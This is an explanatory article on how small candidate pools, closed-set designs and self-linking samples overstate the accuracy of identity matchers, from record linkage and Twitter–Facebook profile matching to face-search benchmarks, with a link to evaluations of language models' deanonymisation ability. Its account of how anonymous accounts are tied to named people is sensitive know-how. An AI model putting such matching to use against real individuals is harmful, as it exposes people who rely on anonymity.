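# How sample size distorts tests of identity matching, and what that means for AI models that identify people

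## How identity matching is tested, and three ways a sample can mislead

Identity matching means working out whose face, profile, record or text something is. Border agencies match faces, and people-search companies match social media accounts. A program that does this, called a matcher, compares the unknown item with the people it has on file and returns either a name or no match. Anyone who relies on a matcher, or worries about its effect on privacy, needs to know how often the names it returns are correct.

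How reliably a matcher can identify someone depends heavily on how many people it has to choose among. Suppose an anonymous post mentions a move from Leeds, a daughter who rows and a job in insurance, and that one person in 100,000 fits all of this. If the author is one of a hundred colleagues at a firm, another colleague is very unlikely to fit, so the details are enough to identify the author. Among the hundred million users of a social network, about a thousand people would fit. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) notes that it is much easier to pick someone out of pictures of five people than out of pictures of a million, and that researchers often test these techniques on small benchmarks, which are closer in size to the firm than to the network.

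The problem is older than modern AI, but language models have made it more pressing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that these models can link anonymous accounts to named people from ordinary posts. Re-identification means finding the person behind data or text that carries no name, and a safety test of an AI model might measure this ability. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to build a weapon. Developers and government institutes use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

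### The terms, in one small example

Suppose an investigator has 100 anonymous forum accounts and a professional directory of 10,000 people, and wants to know who in the directory owns which account. Each account is a query, and the 10,000 people are the candidate pool. (Biometrics, the field that identifies people by face, fingerprint or iris, calls these a probe and a gallery.) Eighty of the accounts belong to people in the directory. The other twenty belong to outsiders, so the correct response for each of those is to name no one. The share of queries with a true match in the pool is the match prior, written π, which is 0.8 here.

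The matcher scores every candidate for similarity to the query and returns the best one if its score clears a threshold. It returns a name for 50 of the 100 accounts. Forty of those names are right, and the other ten are false matches, which link a query to the wrong person. In eight of the false matches, the real owner was in the directory but the matcher picked somebody else. In the other two, the owner was an outsider.

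Precision is the share of the matcher's answers that are right, which here is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall is the share of findable people whom the matcher correctly identifies, which here is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The outsiders do not count against recall because they have no match in the pool.

A stricter threshold trades recall for precision. Say the matcher now answers only 30 times and is right 27 times. Precision rises to 90%, and recall drops to 27 out of 80, or about 34%. The 34% is the matcher's recall at 90% precision. Researchers like to report recall at a fixed precision because a matcher must then meet a standard of accuracy before it gets credit for finding anyone, and wrong matches can do harm. *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (Goga, Loiseau and colleagues, 2015), which sets the bar at 95%, mentions a lawsuit against the people-search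 company Spokeo over inaccurate information that had hurt someone's job prospects.

Because the test includes the twenty outsiders, it is an open-set test, and the matcher has to return no match when an account's owner isn't in the directory. If the investigator had kept only the accounts with an owner in the directory, it would have been a closed-set test.

Statisticians have long measured errors of this kind in record linkage, the practice of deciding which records in separate files belong to the same person. The term first appeared in a 1946 article by Halbert Dunn, head of the US National Office of Vital Statistics, according to *Data Linkage in Australia*. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, trace the first automated method to Newcombe and colleagues, who matched birth records to marriage records in 1959. Their program compared only records whose surnames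 sounded alike, and linked a pair if the agreement between the remaining details was sufficiently more likely for a true match than for a chance one. It found about 98.3% of the true matches (its recall), and about 99.3% of its links were correct (its precision). In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter turned the approach into a formal theory, with a rule for holding error rates at chosen levels. In practice, the real error rates miss those levels because the theory rests on simplifying assumptions, according to Binette and Steorts.

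### The arithmetic of pool size

Take a matcher that reports every candidate whose score clears the threshold, and suppose that a wrong candidate clears it once in 10,000 comparisons. Call this chance *f*, and let *N* be the number of wrong candidates in the pool. A single comparison passes without error with probability 1 − *f*. All *N* of them do so with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

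1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

and the expected number of false matches is simply *N* × *f*.

| Candidates in the pool | Chance of at least one false match | Expected false matches per query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 100 |
| 100,000,000 | practically certain | 10,000 |

An error rate that is harmless at the firm is far too high for the network. In a pool of a hundred million, *f* would have to be one in ten billion to bring the chance of a false match back down to 1%. A matcher that returns only its best candidate gives at most one wrong name per query, but to be returned, the true owner has to outscore every wrong candidate that also passed the threshold.

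The growth is easy to overlook if a tester reports errors per comparison. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) reports that such rates stayed essentially flat as a synthetic pool grew from 1,000 to 64,000 subjects. This is expected, because *f* is a property of one comparison, and a larger pool only adds comparisons. Goga and colleagues show that most of the matches can still be false when the error rate per comparison is low. A matcher that accepts 90% of true pairs and 1% of false ones seems respectable, but given 1,000 true pairs and 999,000 false ones, it returns 900 true matches and 9,990 false ones, a precision of 8%.

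*Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a 2022 note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the same formula for face searches and approximates it as *N* × *f* when *f* is far smaller than 1/*N*. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that *f* is the same for all of them. Look-alikes, people in the pool who resemble the person in the query closely enough to be mistaken for them, break both assumptions because false matches then cluster on certain queries.

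An extreme case shows the bunching. Suppose one query in a hundred comes from a person with a very common name and matches wrongly once in every 100 comparisons, while all other queries never match wrongly. The average false-match rate is still 1 in 10,000. In a pool of 10,000, the formula gives each query a 63% chance of a false match, but only 1% of the queries have any, and those have about a hundred each. The expected total is right, because averages add up whether or not the comparisons are independent, but the formula is wrong about how the false matches are distributed among queries.

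Real look-alikes cluster within families and demographic groups. ISO/IEC (2021), the international standard for testing biometric systems, puts identical twins at three or four per 1,000 births and notes that face recognition sometimes produces far more false matches between people born in the same country than between people from distant ones. NIST's note therefore extends the formula with a separate *f* for each pairing of demographic groups. The number of people in the pool who belong to the query's own group then matters most. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling the number of men in a pool makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women.

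Some face-search algorithms adjust their scores to keep the rate of false alarms constant as the pool grows. NIST warns that the formula does not apply to these algorithms, and that only actual searches will show how their errors differ between groups.

### Missing look-alikes

A test pool can be too small to include the people a matcher is likely to confuse with the right person, even if the pool is drawn at random. If a query has five look-alikes among a hundred million users, a random sample of 1,000 users has about one chance in 20,000 of including any of them. Without look-alikes, the wrong candidates are easy to rule out, and nearly every answer the matcher gives is right.

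Such a test mainly overstates precision. The effect on recall depends on the matcher's design. If a matcher judges each candidate separately against a set threshold, look-alikes do not stop it from accepting the true owner, so recall stays the same. If it returns only the best candidate, a look-alike can outrank the true owner, and recall falls too. In the face-recognition studies that Argueta and colleagues review, this happens because the scores of wrong candidates rise as the pool grows, while the scores of true matches stay about the same.

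Recall at a fixed precision falls under either design, because the matcher has to raise its threshold to exclude look-alikes and so misses some true matches. When Goga and colleagues matched Twitter users to Facebook accounts, recall at 95% precision was about 90% on a random sample and 19% once look-alikes were included.

### No queries without a match

A closed-set test leaves out accounts whose owners are not in the directory, so it misses the false matches those accounts produce. In the running example, dropping the twenty outsiders removes two false matches and raises precision from 80% to 83%. The change is small because outsiders were a small minority, but in real use they may be the majority. Suppose the investigator has 1,000 accounts and only 100 of the owners are in the directory. With the same matcher and threshold, those 100 accounts produce 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones.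 If the matcher still names someone for one outsider in ten, the other 900 accounts produce another 90 wrong answers, and precision falls to 50 out of 150, or 33%.

Recall is 50% throughout. Lermen and colleagues give the general relation. Write *T* for recall, *M* for the share of findable queries that get a wrong name, and *F* for the share of unfindable queries that get any name. Then

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

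If the threshold is fixed, the match prior affects only precision. A closed-set test sets π to 1, which removes the last term, so it gives no information about *F*. A tester who requires 90% precision in an open-set test will again get lower recall.

ISO/IEC requires identification tests to include people who are not in the database. However, *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) observes that most face-identification research assumes every query has a match, an assumption real deployments cannot make. It connects this gap to false arrests in which the person police were looking for was not in the database. According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), open-set face identification has had so little dedicated study that it still lacks standard terms and a standard protocol. This neglect is odd, because testing with people outside the database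 takes almost no extra work. ISO/IEC describes a procedure in which a tester removes one person from the database, searches for them, puts them back and repeats the process with the next person.

### Selection of people

To score a matcher, a tester needs to know the right answers, which are easiest to get for people who have revealed their own identities. When a user links to a LinkedIn page from a forum profile, the link gives the tester a verified match. The tester removes the link and checks whether the matcher can still connect the two profiles. But someone who posts such a link was probably not trying to hide, and may have left other clues as well. Lermen and colleagues, who used this method, acknowledge that these users may not have cared about anonymity and that their tests may therefore overstate recall. Laboratory samples can also be unrepresentative. ISO/IEC warns, for example,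 that a test group of volunteers can under-represent people with disabilities.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses, unlike recall, should carry over to ordinary users, since a well-calibrated matcher should not guess wrongly more often about them. That seems plausible, but it does not support their further conclusion that a guess is likely to be right whatever the setting, because precision also depends on the number of right guesses. If the owners of the original 100 accounts were typical users and half as easy to find, the matcher would get 20 right instead of 40. With the same ten mistakes, its precision would fall from 80% to 67%. Testing on people who are easy to find therefore inflates recall, and it also inflates precision unless mistakes are proportionally rarer among typical users.

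### Why a full-population test need not search everyone

A full-population test is one whose result holds for everyone the matcher would face in use. Searching the whole network is one way to get such a result, but few testers have that access. It is also unnecessary, because nearly all of the hundred million candidates have no realistic chance of clearing the threshold for a given query, and leaving them out doesn't change the result. For each query, Goga and colleagues therefore collected the candidates whom the matcher could plausibly mistake for the owner and tested against those. They found these candidates through Facebook's name search, which works much like Newcombe's rule of comparing only surnames that sound alike.

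A tester who uses this shortcut must count false matches per query, because an error rate per comparison means little in a pool made up of look-alikes. The search that gathers the look-alikes can also miss some. For example, a search by name will not return a stranger with a different name but the same city and many of the same friends. Any missed look-alikes could only have added false matches, so the measured precision is an upper limit.

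Queries can be a sample too, if they are drawn at random. Four hundred findable queries are enough to estimate recall to within about five percentage points, whether the network has a million users or a billion. But neither more queries nor a complete candidate pool can correct a biased draw. ISO/IEC allows testers to reweight an unrepresentative group, but they need to know how the group differs from everyone else. That is very hard to establish for people who keep their identities secret because, as Lermen and colleagues concede, nobody can check a match for a user who has never revealed who they are.

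## Matching Twitter users to Facebook: 90% recall in the sample, 19% at scale

By 2015, researchers had published many programs for matching a person's profiles on different social networks, some with reported precision and recall of around 90%. Most researchers had tested theirs on small random samples. Goga and colleagues wanted to know whether such results would hold on a real network with hundreds of millions of users. They built typical matching programs and tested them twice on the same Twitter users, first against a random sample of Facebook profiles and then against the Facebook profiles most likely to be mistaken for theirs.

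Each matcher takes one Twitter profile and searches Facebook for the same person. It scores how similar two profiles are on five things that users often make public: real name, screen name (the name in the profile's web address), location, profile photo and friends. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, turns the five scores into a probability that both profiles belong to one person. The matcher reports a match if that probability exceeds a threshold.

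### Four properties of an attribute

Goga and colleagues describe each attribute by four properties. Availability, *A*, is the share of people with profiles on both networks who show the attribute on both. Consistency, *C*, is the share of those people whose two values are similar enough to clear a threshold. A matcher that relies on a single attribute finds the people who meet both conditions and nobody else, so

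recall = *C* × *A*

For Twitter and Facebook, the figures were as follows.

| Attribute | Shown on both networks (*A*) | Similar when shown (*C*) | Recall from this attribute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real name | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| Screen name | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Friends | 43% | 79% | 34% |
| Location | 30% | 77% | 23% |
| Profile photo | 69% | 12% | 8% |

The thresholds behind this table are based on the judgement of paid workers, who decided which pairs of values agreed. For friends, the researchers required two in common instead. About 7% of people had no consistent attribute, so a matcher of this kind could find at most 93% of people.

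The other two properties concern wrong matches. Discriminability, *D*, is the chance that no stranger's profile clears the threshold. Non-impersonability, *nI*, is the chance that a profile made to impersonate the person fails to clear it. An impersonator can copy names and photos much more easily than friends. Of 1.4 million random Twitter profiles, 18,662 had at least one near-duplicate on Twitter, which suggests that roughly 1% of users may have an impersonator.

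Because a tester can seldom tell an impersonator from a namesake, Goga and colleagues measure both together. Their "effective discriminability", written *D̃*, is the share of queries for which no wrong profile of either sort clears the threshold. If each person has at most one Facebook profile, then

precision ≤ recall / (recall + 1 − *D̃*)

The average number of right answers per query equals the recall. The matcher returns at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − *D̃*, so the average number of wrong answers per query is at least 1 − *D̃*. Dividing the right answers by all the answers gives the upper limit on precision. Precision falls below this limit when the matcher returns several wrong answers for some queries, or when some queries have no match.

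For 60% of the Twitter users, Facebook had a stranger with exactly the same real name, so *D̃* for names is at most 0.4. Matching on names has a recall of 77%, so its precision can't exceed 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.6), or 56%. The actual figure would be much lower, because many strangers can share a user's name and the formula counts them all as one.

Of the four properties, only discriminability depends strongly on the size of the network. Availability and consistency describe one person's own two profiles, and non-impersonability describes copies of that person's profile, so adding strangers doesn't change them. Discriminability requires every stranger to stay below the threshold. If *N* strangers each cleared it independently with probability *f*, discriminability would be (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is the pool-size formula again.

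Among randomly chosen Facebook profiles, names seemed to tell people apart well. The stranger with the name most similar to the Twitter user's scored around 0.75 for similarity, where 1 means identical, while many true matches scored close to 1. But on Facebook as a whole, there was often a stranger whose name was more similar to the Twitter user's than the name on the user's own Facebook profile.

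### An answer key from email addresses

Many earlier studies took their known matches from people who publish links between their own accounts. Goga's team instead started with email addresses that colleagues had collected for a spam study, on a machine that a criminal network had instructed to send spam. At the time, several social networks had a "Friend Finder" that let users look up their friends by email address. When the same address led to both a Twitter profile and a Facebook profile, the researchers counted the two as a matched pair, which gave them 4,182 pairs.

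Spammers write to the general public, so the list should represent ordinary users fairly well. The researchers checked this by comparing the Twitter accounts with randomly chosen ones, and found similar account ages, follower counts and numbers of tweets. The method still misses anyone who registered the two accounts under different addresses, which people who want to keep the accounts separate might well do.

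For comparison, they also collected 76,332 Twitter–Facebook pairs from Google+, a social network that let users list their other profiles.

### Two sets of candidates for the same people

In the first test, the researchers imitated the earlier studies. They took 850 matched pairs at random from the email-based key and compared every Twitter profile in the sample with every Facebook profile in it. Of the resulting 722,500 pairs, 850 are true matches.

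For the second test, they kept the same Twitter users and changed the candidates. They used Facebook's people search to collect profiles with the same or a similar real name or screen name, rather than searching all of Facebook. Goga (2014) describes the method in *Matching User Accounts Across Online Social Networks*, the doctoral thesis the paper came from. The search returned mostly exact matches, so Goga also searched for variations. For a user called Franklin Delano Roosevelt, these would include Franklin Delano, Delano Roosevelt and Franklin Roosevelt. This produced an average of about 320 similarly named Facebook profiles per Twitter user, or just over 270,000 pairs in total.

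The second test therefore has 320 candidates per query, compared with 850 in the first, even though it represents a network of more than a billion people.

How well the search results stand in for all of Facebook depends on which profiles the name search missed. The search found the true Facebook profile for 70% of the Twitter users. In those cases, Goga and colleagues argue that it also found every stranger whose name was more similar to the user's than the true profile's name was. The search returned much less similar names too. The least similar name retrieved for a user had a median similarity score of 0.5, compared with 0.97 for true matches. For the other 30% of users, adding the missing true profile by hand did not significantly change the results.

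Because look-alikes with different names are missing, the measured precision is an upper bound on precision across Facebook as a whole. People with two Facebook profiles create a small bias the other way, because the answer key lists only one profile per person and the test counted the second as a false match. Facebook forbids duplicate profiles, and the researchers expected few of them.

Searching by name makes sense here because these matchers rely heavily on names. In another part of the thesis, Goga matched Flickr users to Twitter by the places they posted from. Namesakes would have been the wrong look-alikes for that matcher, so Goga gathered people who had tweeted from the same city, 75,747 of them for the San Francisco area. Anyone who copies the method has to choose look-alikes by the features the matcher uses.

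### What happened to the matchers

The researchers trained four standard types of classifier on the random sample. At 95% precision, three of them reached recall above 90% when tested on that sample, and the fourth, logistic regression, reached 85%. These results made profile matching look nearly solved.

All four classifiers did much worse against the look-alikes. Only one, a support vector machine, could still reach 95% precision, with 15% recall. Naive Bayes, which had been among the best on the random sample, found 23% of the users at 4.5% precision, or about 21 wrong matches for every right one.

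| Matcher | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Random | over 90% | 95% |
| Support vector machine | Random | over 90% | 95% |
| Naive Bayes | Look-alikes | 23% | 4.5% |
| Support vector machine | Look-alikes | 15% | 95% |
| Naive Bayes in two stages | Look-alikes | 23% | 88% |
| Support vector machine, retrained | Look-alikes | 19% | 95% |
| Retrained, best candidate only | Look-alikes | 26% | 95% |
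| Retrained, best candidate if clearly ahead | Look-alikes | 29% | 95% |

The random test overstated the matchers' accuracy and did not show which one to use. Naive Bayes treats each attribute as a separate piece of evidence. In a random sample, a similar name is nearly enough to identify a match, so the classifier learned to rely on names and then accepted many namesakes at scale. A support vector machine weighs the attributes in combination, so it can learn that a matching name is weak evidence unless another attribute also matches.

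The classifiers did poorly partly because they had trained only on easy examples. When the researchers added 850 look-alikes to the training data, the support vector machine's recall at 95% precision rose from 15% to 19%, which they give as the practical result for this type of matcher. They improved Naive Bayes by using one classifier to discard people with clearly different names and another to decide among those who remained. This raised precision from 4.5% to 88% with no loss of recall.

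But recall stayed low whatever the researchers tried, because most people's public profiles don't contain enough to tell them from their namesakes. Friends were the attribute that could tell them apart. Of the true matches that the retrained matcher found at 95% precision, 91% had friends in common across the two networks, compared with only 17% of those it missed. When the researchers lowered the threshold until recall reached 33%, the matcher began to accept people without shared friends, and precision collapsed. (The paper puts it at 0.02%, which is impossibly low, because even if the matcher had accepted all 270,000 pairs, a third of the 850 true matches would make up 0.1% of them. It may be a slip for 0.02, or 2%.) Without friends as an attribute, the researchers' best result was 11% recall at 90% precision.

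The matchers in the last two rows of the table also use the fact that Facebook allows each person only one profile, so at most one candidate can be right. Returning only the most probable candidate raised recall to 26%. Returning it only when it was clearly ahead of the runner-up raised recall to 29%. With this rule, the matcher returns nothing if a query could be any of several Jennifer Clarks in New York. The test included at most 850 Twitter users, so the rise from 26% to 29% could be partly chance, but the fall from over 90% to 15% is too large to be chance.

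Goga's thesis had found much the same a year earlier, with 1,000 Twitter users and somewhat different matchers. Its first matcher performed much like the paper's invented example of a matcher with 90% recall but 8% precision. It found 89% of the true pairs but wrongly accepted 1% of roughly a million false ones, so its precision was 8%. A much stricter threshold gave 83% recall at 89% precision, but against look-alikes, precision never rose above 2.5%. At the threshold Goga chose for the look-alike test, the matcher matched most of the Twitter users to at least 100 different Facebook profiles each. A redesigned matcher, with separate steps for discarding obvious strangers, choosing among similar candidates and checking the winner, reached 21% recall at 98% precision.

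### People did only somewhat better

A low score could mean that the matchers were poor or that the task was impossible. To find out which, Goga and colleagues gave the task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker saw a Twitter profile and the ten most similar Facebook profiles, and could decline to choose. Three workers judged each of 200 Twitter users, and an answer counted when at least two agreed.

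The workers picked the right profile for 40% of the users and a wrong one for 4%. The paper reports this as 40% recall at 96% precision, but by the usual definition the precision is 91%, so the comparison with the matcher's 29% recall at 95% precision slightly overstates the workers' performance. When the researchers always included the true profile among the ten, the workers picked it for 58% of the users.

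For a large share of users, then, the public profiles contained too little information for anyone to match them. Goga also examined the users whom the workers had found and the thesis's matcher had missed. In 58% of these cases, the workers said they had recognised the same person in different photos, while the matcher could only detect copies of the same picture.

### Twitter users who are not on Facebook

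Every Twitter user in both tests had a Facebook profile, so both were closed-set tests. To test the matcher on users with no matching profile, Goga and colleagues removed the true match from each user's candidates and reran the version with the runner-up rule. It should have returned nothing, and it returned a profile for only 1% of the users. About half of those profiles turned out to show the right person, because they were duplicates or had been made by impersonators.

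The researchers conclude that the matcher is reliable when the person has no matching account. Whether that is enough depends on how many queries have a match. The estimates here assume that the 1% applies at the threshold that gave 29% recall and 95% precision. Goga's thesis cites a 2009 survey in which 91% of Twitter users also had a Facebook account. If 91% of queries have a match, precision drops by less than half a percentage point, so the closed-set design inflated precision only slightly in this case. If only 10% of queries had a match, precision would be about 73%.

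Goga also tried the thesis's matcher on 300 active Twitter accounts without knowing which of their owners were on Facebook. It returned a profile for 16% of the accounts with fewer than 100 followers, 17% of those with 100 to 1,000, and 7% of those with more than 1,000. The last group probably included many celebrities and organisations, which have Facebook pages but no personal profile. Because the correct matches were unknown, the trial measured how often the matcher returned a profile, but not how often that profile was correct.

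### People who link their own accounts

The Google+ users allowed the researchers to measure a separate bias. People who list their other profiles are more likely to fill them in and to use similar screen names across them. Of the Google+ users, 96% had a photo on Twitter, compared with 69% of the users found by email. According to the thesis, 60% used similar screen names on Twitter and Facebook, compared with 40% in the email group.

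At 95% precision, the retrained support vector machine correctly matched 50% of the Google+ users, who had linked their own accounts, but only 19% of the users identified by email. Even with look-alikes included, a test on people who link their own accounts would have overstated recall more than twofold.

*Finding Nemo* (2012), an earlier study of a system that looks up Twitter users on Facebook, tested it on 543 people chosen at random from 505,466 who had themselves listed their accounts on several networks. Everyone on that list was willing to be found, so choosing from it at random does not make the 543 representative of Twitter users in general.

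### How far the 19% applies

The 19% recall is for Twitter and Facebook, a difficult pair because people's profiles on the two were among the least consistent of the pairs that Goga and colleagues studied. A matcher should do better between LinkedIn and Facebook, where 97% of people used similar real names and 71% used similar screen names, but the researchers didn't test one against look-alikes there.

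The 19% figure also reflects the methods of 2015. The matchers could not recognise faces, ignored the text of people's posts, and processed one Twitter profile at a time, so they could not use the wider pattern of who knows whom. Current systems can use all of this, and their recall could be far higher. The comparison between the two tests is less dated, because both used the same people and the same matcher, and only the candidates differed. A better matcher might lose less recall at scale, but testing it on a random sample of strangers would not show how much it loses.

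### Later studies and pool size

Several later studies still used small pools and relied on people who link their own accounts. *Semi-Supervised Variational User Identity Linkage via Noise-Aware Self-Learning* (2021) tested a deep-learning method on five public datasets, the largest of which has about 7,000 people on one side. Its Twitter–Flickr dataset contains 3,259 Twitter users, 85% of whom have a match among 4,308 Flickr users. The correct matches come from about.me, where people list their own profiles.

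Halimi and Ayday (2020) did vary the size of the pool, but over a narrow range. In *Efficient Quantification of Profile Matching Risk in Social Networks Using Belief Propagation*, which cites the 2015 paper for its four properties, they searched for 100 people in a pool that grew from 100 to 1,000, again with self-linked accounts as the key. On their Google+ and Twitter data, the share of people matched correctly fell from 82% to 72%. They consider this a small loss and evidence that the method scales. It may scale, but ten points is a lot to lose over a tenfold increase, and a network of a billion people is a million times larger than their largest pool.

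A related paper, *Profile Matching Across Online Social Networks* (2020), reports that precision and recall do not fall at all as the dataset grows, but that experiment used only people who had a match. Elsewhere in the paper, a version of the method that compared only friendship patterns on Flickr had 93% precision with 500 people on each side, all of whom had a match. With 1,000 people on each side, only half of whom had a match, precision was 72%.

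The choice of metric can also hide the problem. *User Identity Linkage in Social Media Using Linguistic and Social Interaction Features* (2023) reports AUC, the chance that a random true pair scores higher than a random false one. With 200 linked users, AUC was about 99.5% when the test included few false pairs and 87.3% when it included all 39,800 possible ones. The paper calls the second figure quite satisfactory, but it means that roughly 25 of the 199 wrong candidates for a typical user score higher than the right one. Like an error rate per comparison, AUC does not reflect the number of comparisons. A review, *User Identity Linkage on Social Networks* (2024), collects results that ten groups reported for a single Foursquare–Twitter dataset. Its table lists precision, recall and AUC but not the number of candidates in each test, so readers can't tell how hard each test was.

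Two studies worked with nearly whole networks. Panchenko, Babaev and Obiedkov (2019), in *Large-Scale Parallel Matching of Social Network Profiles*, took 90 million profiles from VKontakte, a Russian social network, and looked for the same people among 3 million Facebook profiles. Their method first finds people with similar names and then compares friend lists, giving more weight to friends with rare names. It accepts the best candidate only if its score is at least five times the runner-up's. They report 98% precision and 54% recall, far better than the 2015 result. The method had complete friend lists for the VKontakte users, so this fits the earlier finding that friends distinguish people who share a name.

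However, only the pool was realistic. The test measured accuracy on 92,488 people who had linked to Facebook from their VKontakte page, so all of them had a match to find. At most about 3% of the 90 million VKontakte users could have had one, so the 98% figure excludes most of the opportunities for error. The recall figure looks doubtful too. The method matched 644,334 people in all. Panchenko and colleagues estimate that 88% of Russian-speaking Facebook users also had a VKontakte account, which would make about 2.5 million Facebook profiles findable. Even if every match was right, recall would be 25%, less than half of what they measured on people who link their own accounts. The overlap estimate is rough, but it would have to be as low as 40% for the two recall figures to agree.

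*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) comes closer to the approach of Goga and colleagues. The researchers studied the move of academics from Twitter to Bluesky, a rival network, and had to determine which of 276,431 academics had accounts among Bluesky's 16.7 million users. To build an answer key, they drew 1,500 of the academics at random and had people search for each one by hand. They didn't filter the academics first because that would have favoured easy matches. The search found 267 of them on Bluesky, and for each the researchers added three look-alikes as wrong answers.

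The matcher first searches by name, handle and profile description to retrieve up to 30 candidates for each academic, and these include the right one 87% of the time. DistilBERT, an older and smaller language model, then judges each candidate. On a test set of 57 true pairs and 106 false ones, its precision was 97% and its recall 93%. The 97% may not hold in actual use, where there were up to 30 candidates per person and most people had no Bluesky account at all.

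The study's numbers allow a rough check. The hand search found 17.8% of the sampled academics on Bluesky. The matcher's two steps combined should find about 81% of those, or 14.4% of all the academics, but it reported matches for 18%. If the hand search was complete, about a fifth of the reported matches were wrong, and precision was closer to 80% than to 97%. Precision could be higher than that, because the hand search may have missed some accounts and its sample of 1,500 leaves an error of about two percentage points either way. Hand-labelling a sample of the matcher's final answers would measure precision directly.

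## Face recognition: from small photo sets to galleries of millions

Names are a poor way to find someone on Facebook because so many strangers share them. Faces differ much more from person to person, so a face matcher could lose less accuracy than a name matcher would as the pool grows. In 2015, even the best systems lost about a quarter of their accuracy in a pool of a million. By 2023, the best system lost almost no accuracy in a pool of 12 million people when the photos were good.

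### Labeled Faces in the Wild

From 2007, the standard test of face recognition was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 13,000 news photos of about 5,000 people, mostly celebrities. "In the wild" means that nobody controlled the pose, lighting or expression. *Unconstrained Face Verification using Deep CNN Features* (2015) describes the usual procedure, which uses 3,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 3,000 pairs of photos of two different people. For each pair, the algorithm decides whether the two photos match. Researchers call this task verification, and a phone does this when it checks its owner's face.

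*The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) counted eleven methods that had scored above 99% on LFW within about a year, better than the estimated human score. The best reached 99.77%. Five LFW pairs are mislabeled, so a perfect algorithm would score only 99.9%.

These scores are a poor guide to accuracy in searches, because 3,000 non-matching pairs are too few to measure a very low error rate. Google's FaceNet scored 99.6%. If its error rate was the same for matching and non-matching pairs, it accepted about 0.4% of the non-matching pairs as matches. At that rate, a search among a million strangers would produce about 4,000 false matches. Even an algorithm that made no mistakes on the 3,000 pairs could have a true error rate of one in 1,000, which would mean a thousand false matches per search.

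### A million distractors

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman's team at the University of Washington built MegaFace to measure how well algorithms perform with large pools. They used about a million Flickr photos of more than 690,000 people as distractors, meaning strangers who are never the right answer.

The main queries were 50 photos each of 80 celebrities. For each search, the researchers added one other photo of the same celebrity to the pool, and the algorithm ranked the pool by similarity to the query. The search succeeded if that photo ranked first. The researchers kept the queries the same while increasing the number of distractors in steps from ten to a million, so any loss of accuracy came from the larger pool.

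The leading algorithms succeeded more than 95% of the time with ten distractors, which the researchers consider equivalent to LFW, but did far worse with a million.

| System | Photos used in training | Success on celebrities | Success across ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceN, large version (NTechLab) | 18 million | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| FaceNet (Google) | over 500 million | 70.5% | 74.6% |
| FaceAll (Beijing) | 839,000 | 64.8% | 25.0% |
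| BareBonesFR | 365,000 | 59.4% | 12.3% |
| FaceN, small version (NTechLab) | 494,000 | 58.2% | 29.2% |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The last column comes from a second set of queries, which show 82 people at different ages, sometimes more than 40 years apart. A simple older method that scored 70% on LFW fell below 10% in the million-face searches.

The small pool had also hidden differences between the algorithms and between easy and hard photos. Changing the angle of the head made little difference to the best systems with 1,000 distractors, but a large difference with a million.

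MegaFace had two weaknesses as a test of search. It was a closed-set test, which *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) describes as common among academic benchmarks. Its photos were also public, so the researchers could only ask entrants not to train on the query photos and trust them to comply.

### The NIST one-to-many test

NIST's test of face search, FRTE 1:N (called FRVT 1:N until 2023), avoids both problems. Developers submit software instead of results, and NIST runs it on photos they never see. Grother (2026), one of the NIST scientists behind the test, calls these datasets "sequestered" in the talk *Face Recognition*. Developers therefore can't tune their software to the test photos, and NIST can use sensitive images without publishing them. People who test the safety of AI models might copy this arrangement.

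The main collection holds 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. Smaller collections contain side views, webcam images and press photos.

NIST searches for people who are in the pool and for people who aren't, and reports an error rate for each group. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the pool that fail to return the right person, which equals 1 minus recall. The false positive identification rate, *F* in the earlier precision formula, is the share of searches for people outside the pool that return anyone above the threshold. NIST compares algorithms by their miss rates at a fixed false positive rate, for example 0.3%, so an algorithm can't improve its result by accepting more candidates.

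A false positive rate of 0.3% per search is hard to achieve in a large pool. If comparisons were independent, a system searching 12 million people would achieve it only if wrong candidates passed the threshold about once in four billion comparisons. Apple advertises a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID. That may be enough to protect one phone, but it would produce an average of about 12 false matches per search of 12 million people.

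NIST also runs a version of the test without a threshold, which makes search look easier because the algorithm only has to return a ranked list for a person to review. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score so low that a false match could have scored as well. MegaFace would count such a search as a success, but a system that acts without human review would have to reject the match or risk accepting many wrong ones.

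Because the data is secret, outsiders can't check the photos for mistakes. NIST (2021) removed a batch of bad test images, including tattoos of faces, faces printed on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall behind the intended person, and every algorithm's miss rate fell. Klare (2025), a scientist at the face-recognition company ROC, asks in the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* whether some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the answer key, and suggests that NIST publish an analysis of them.

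### Miss rates among 12 million people

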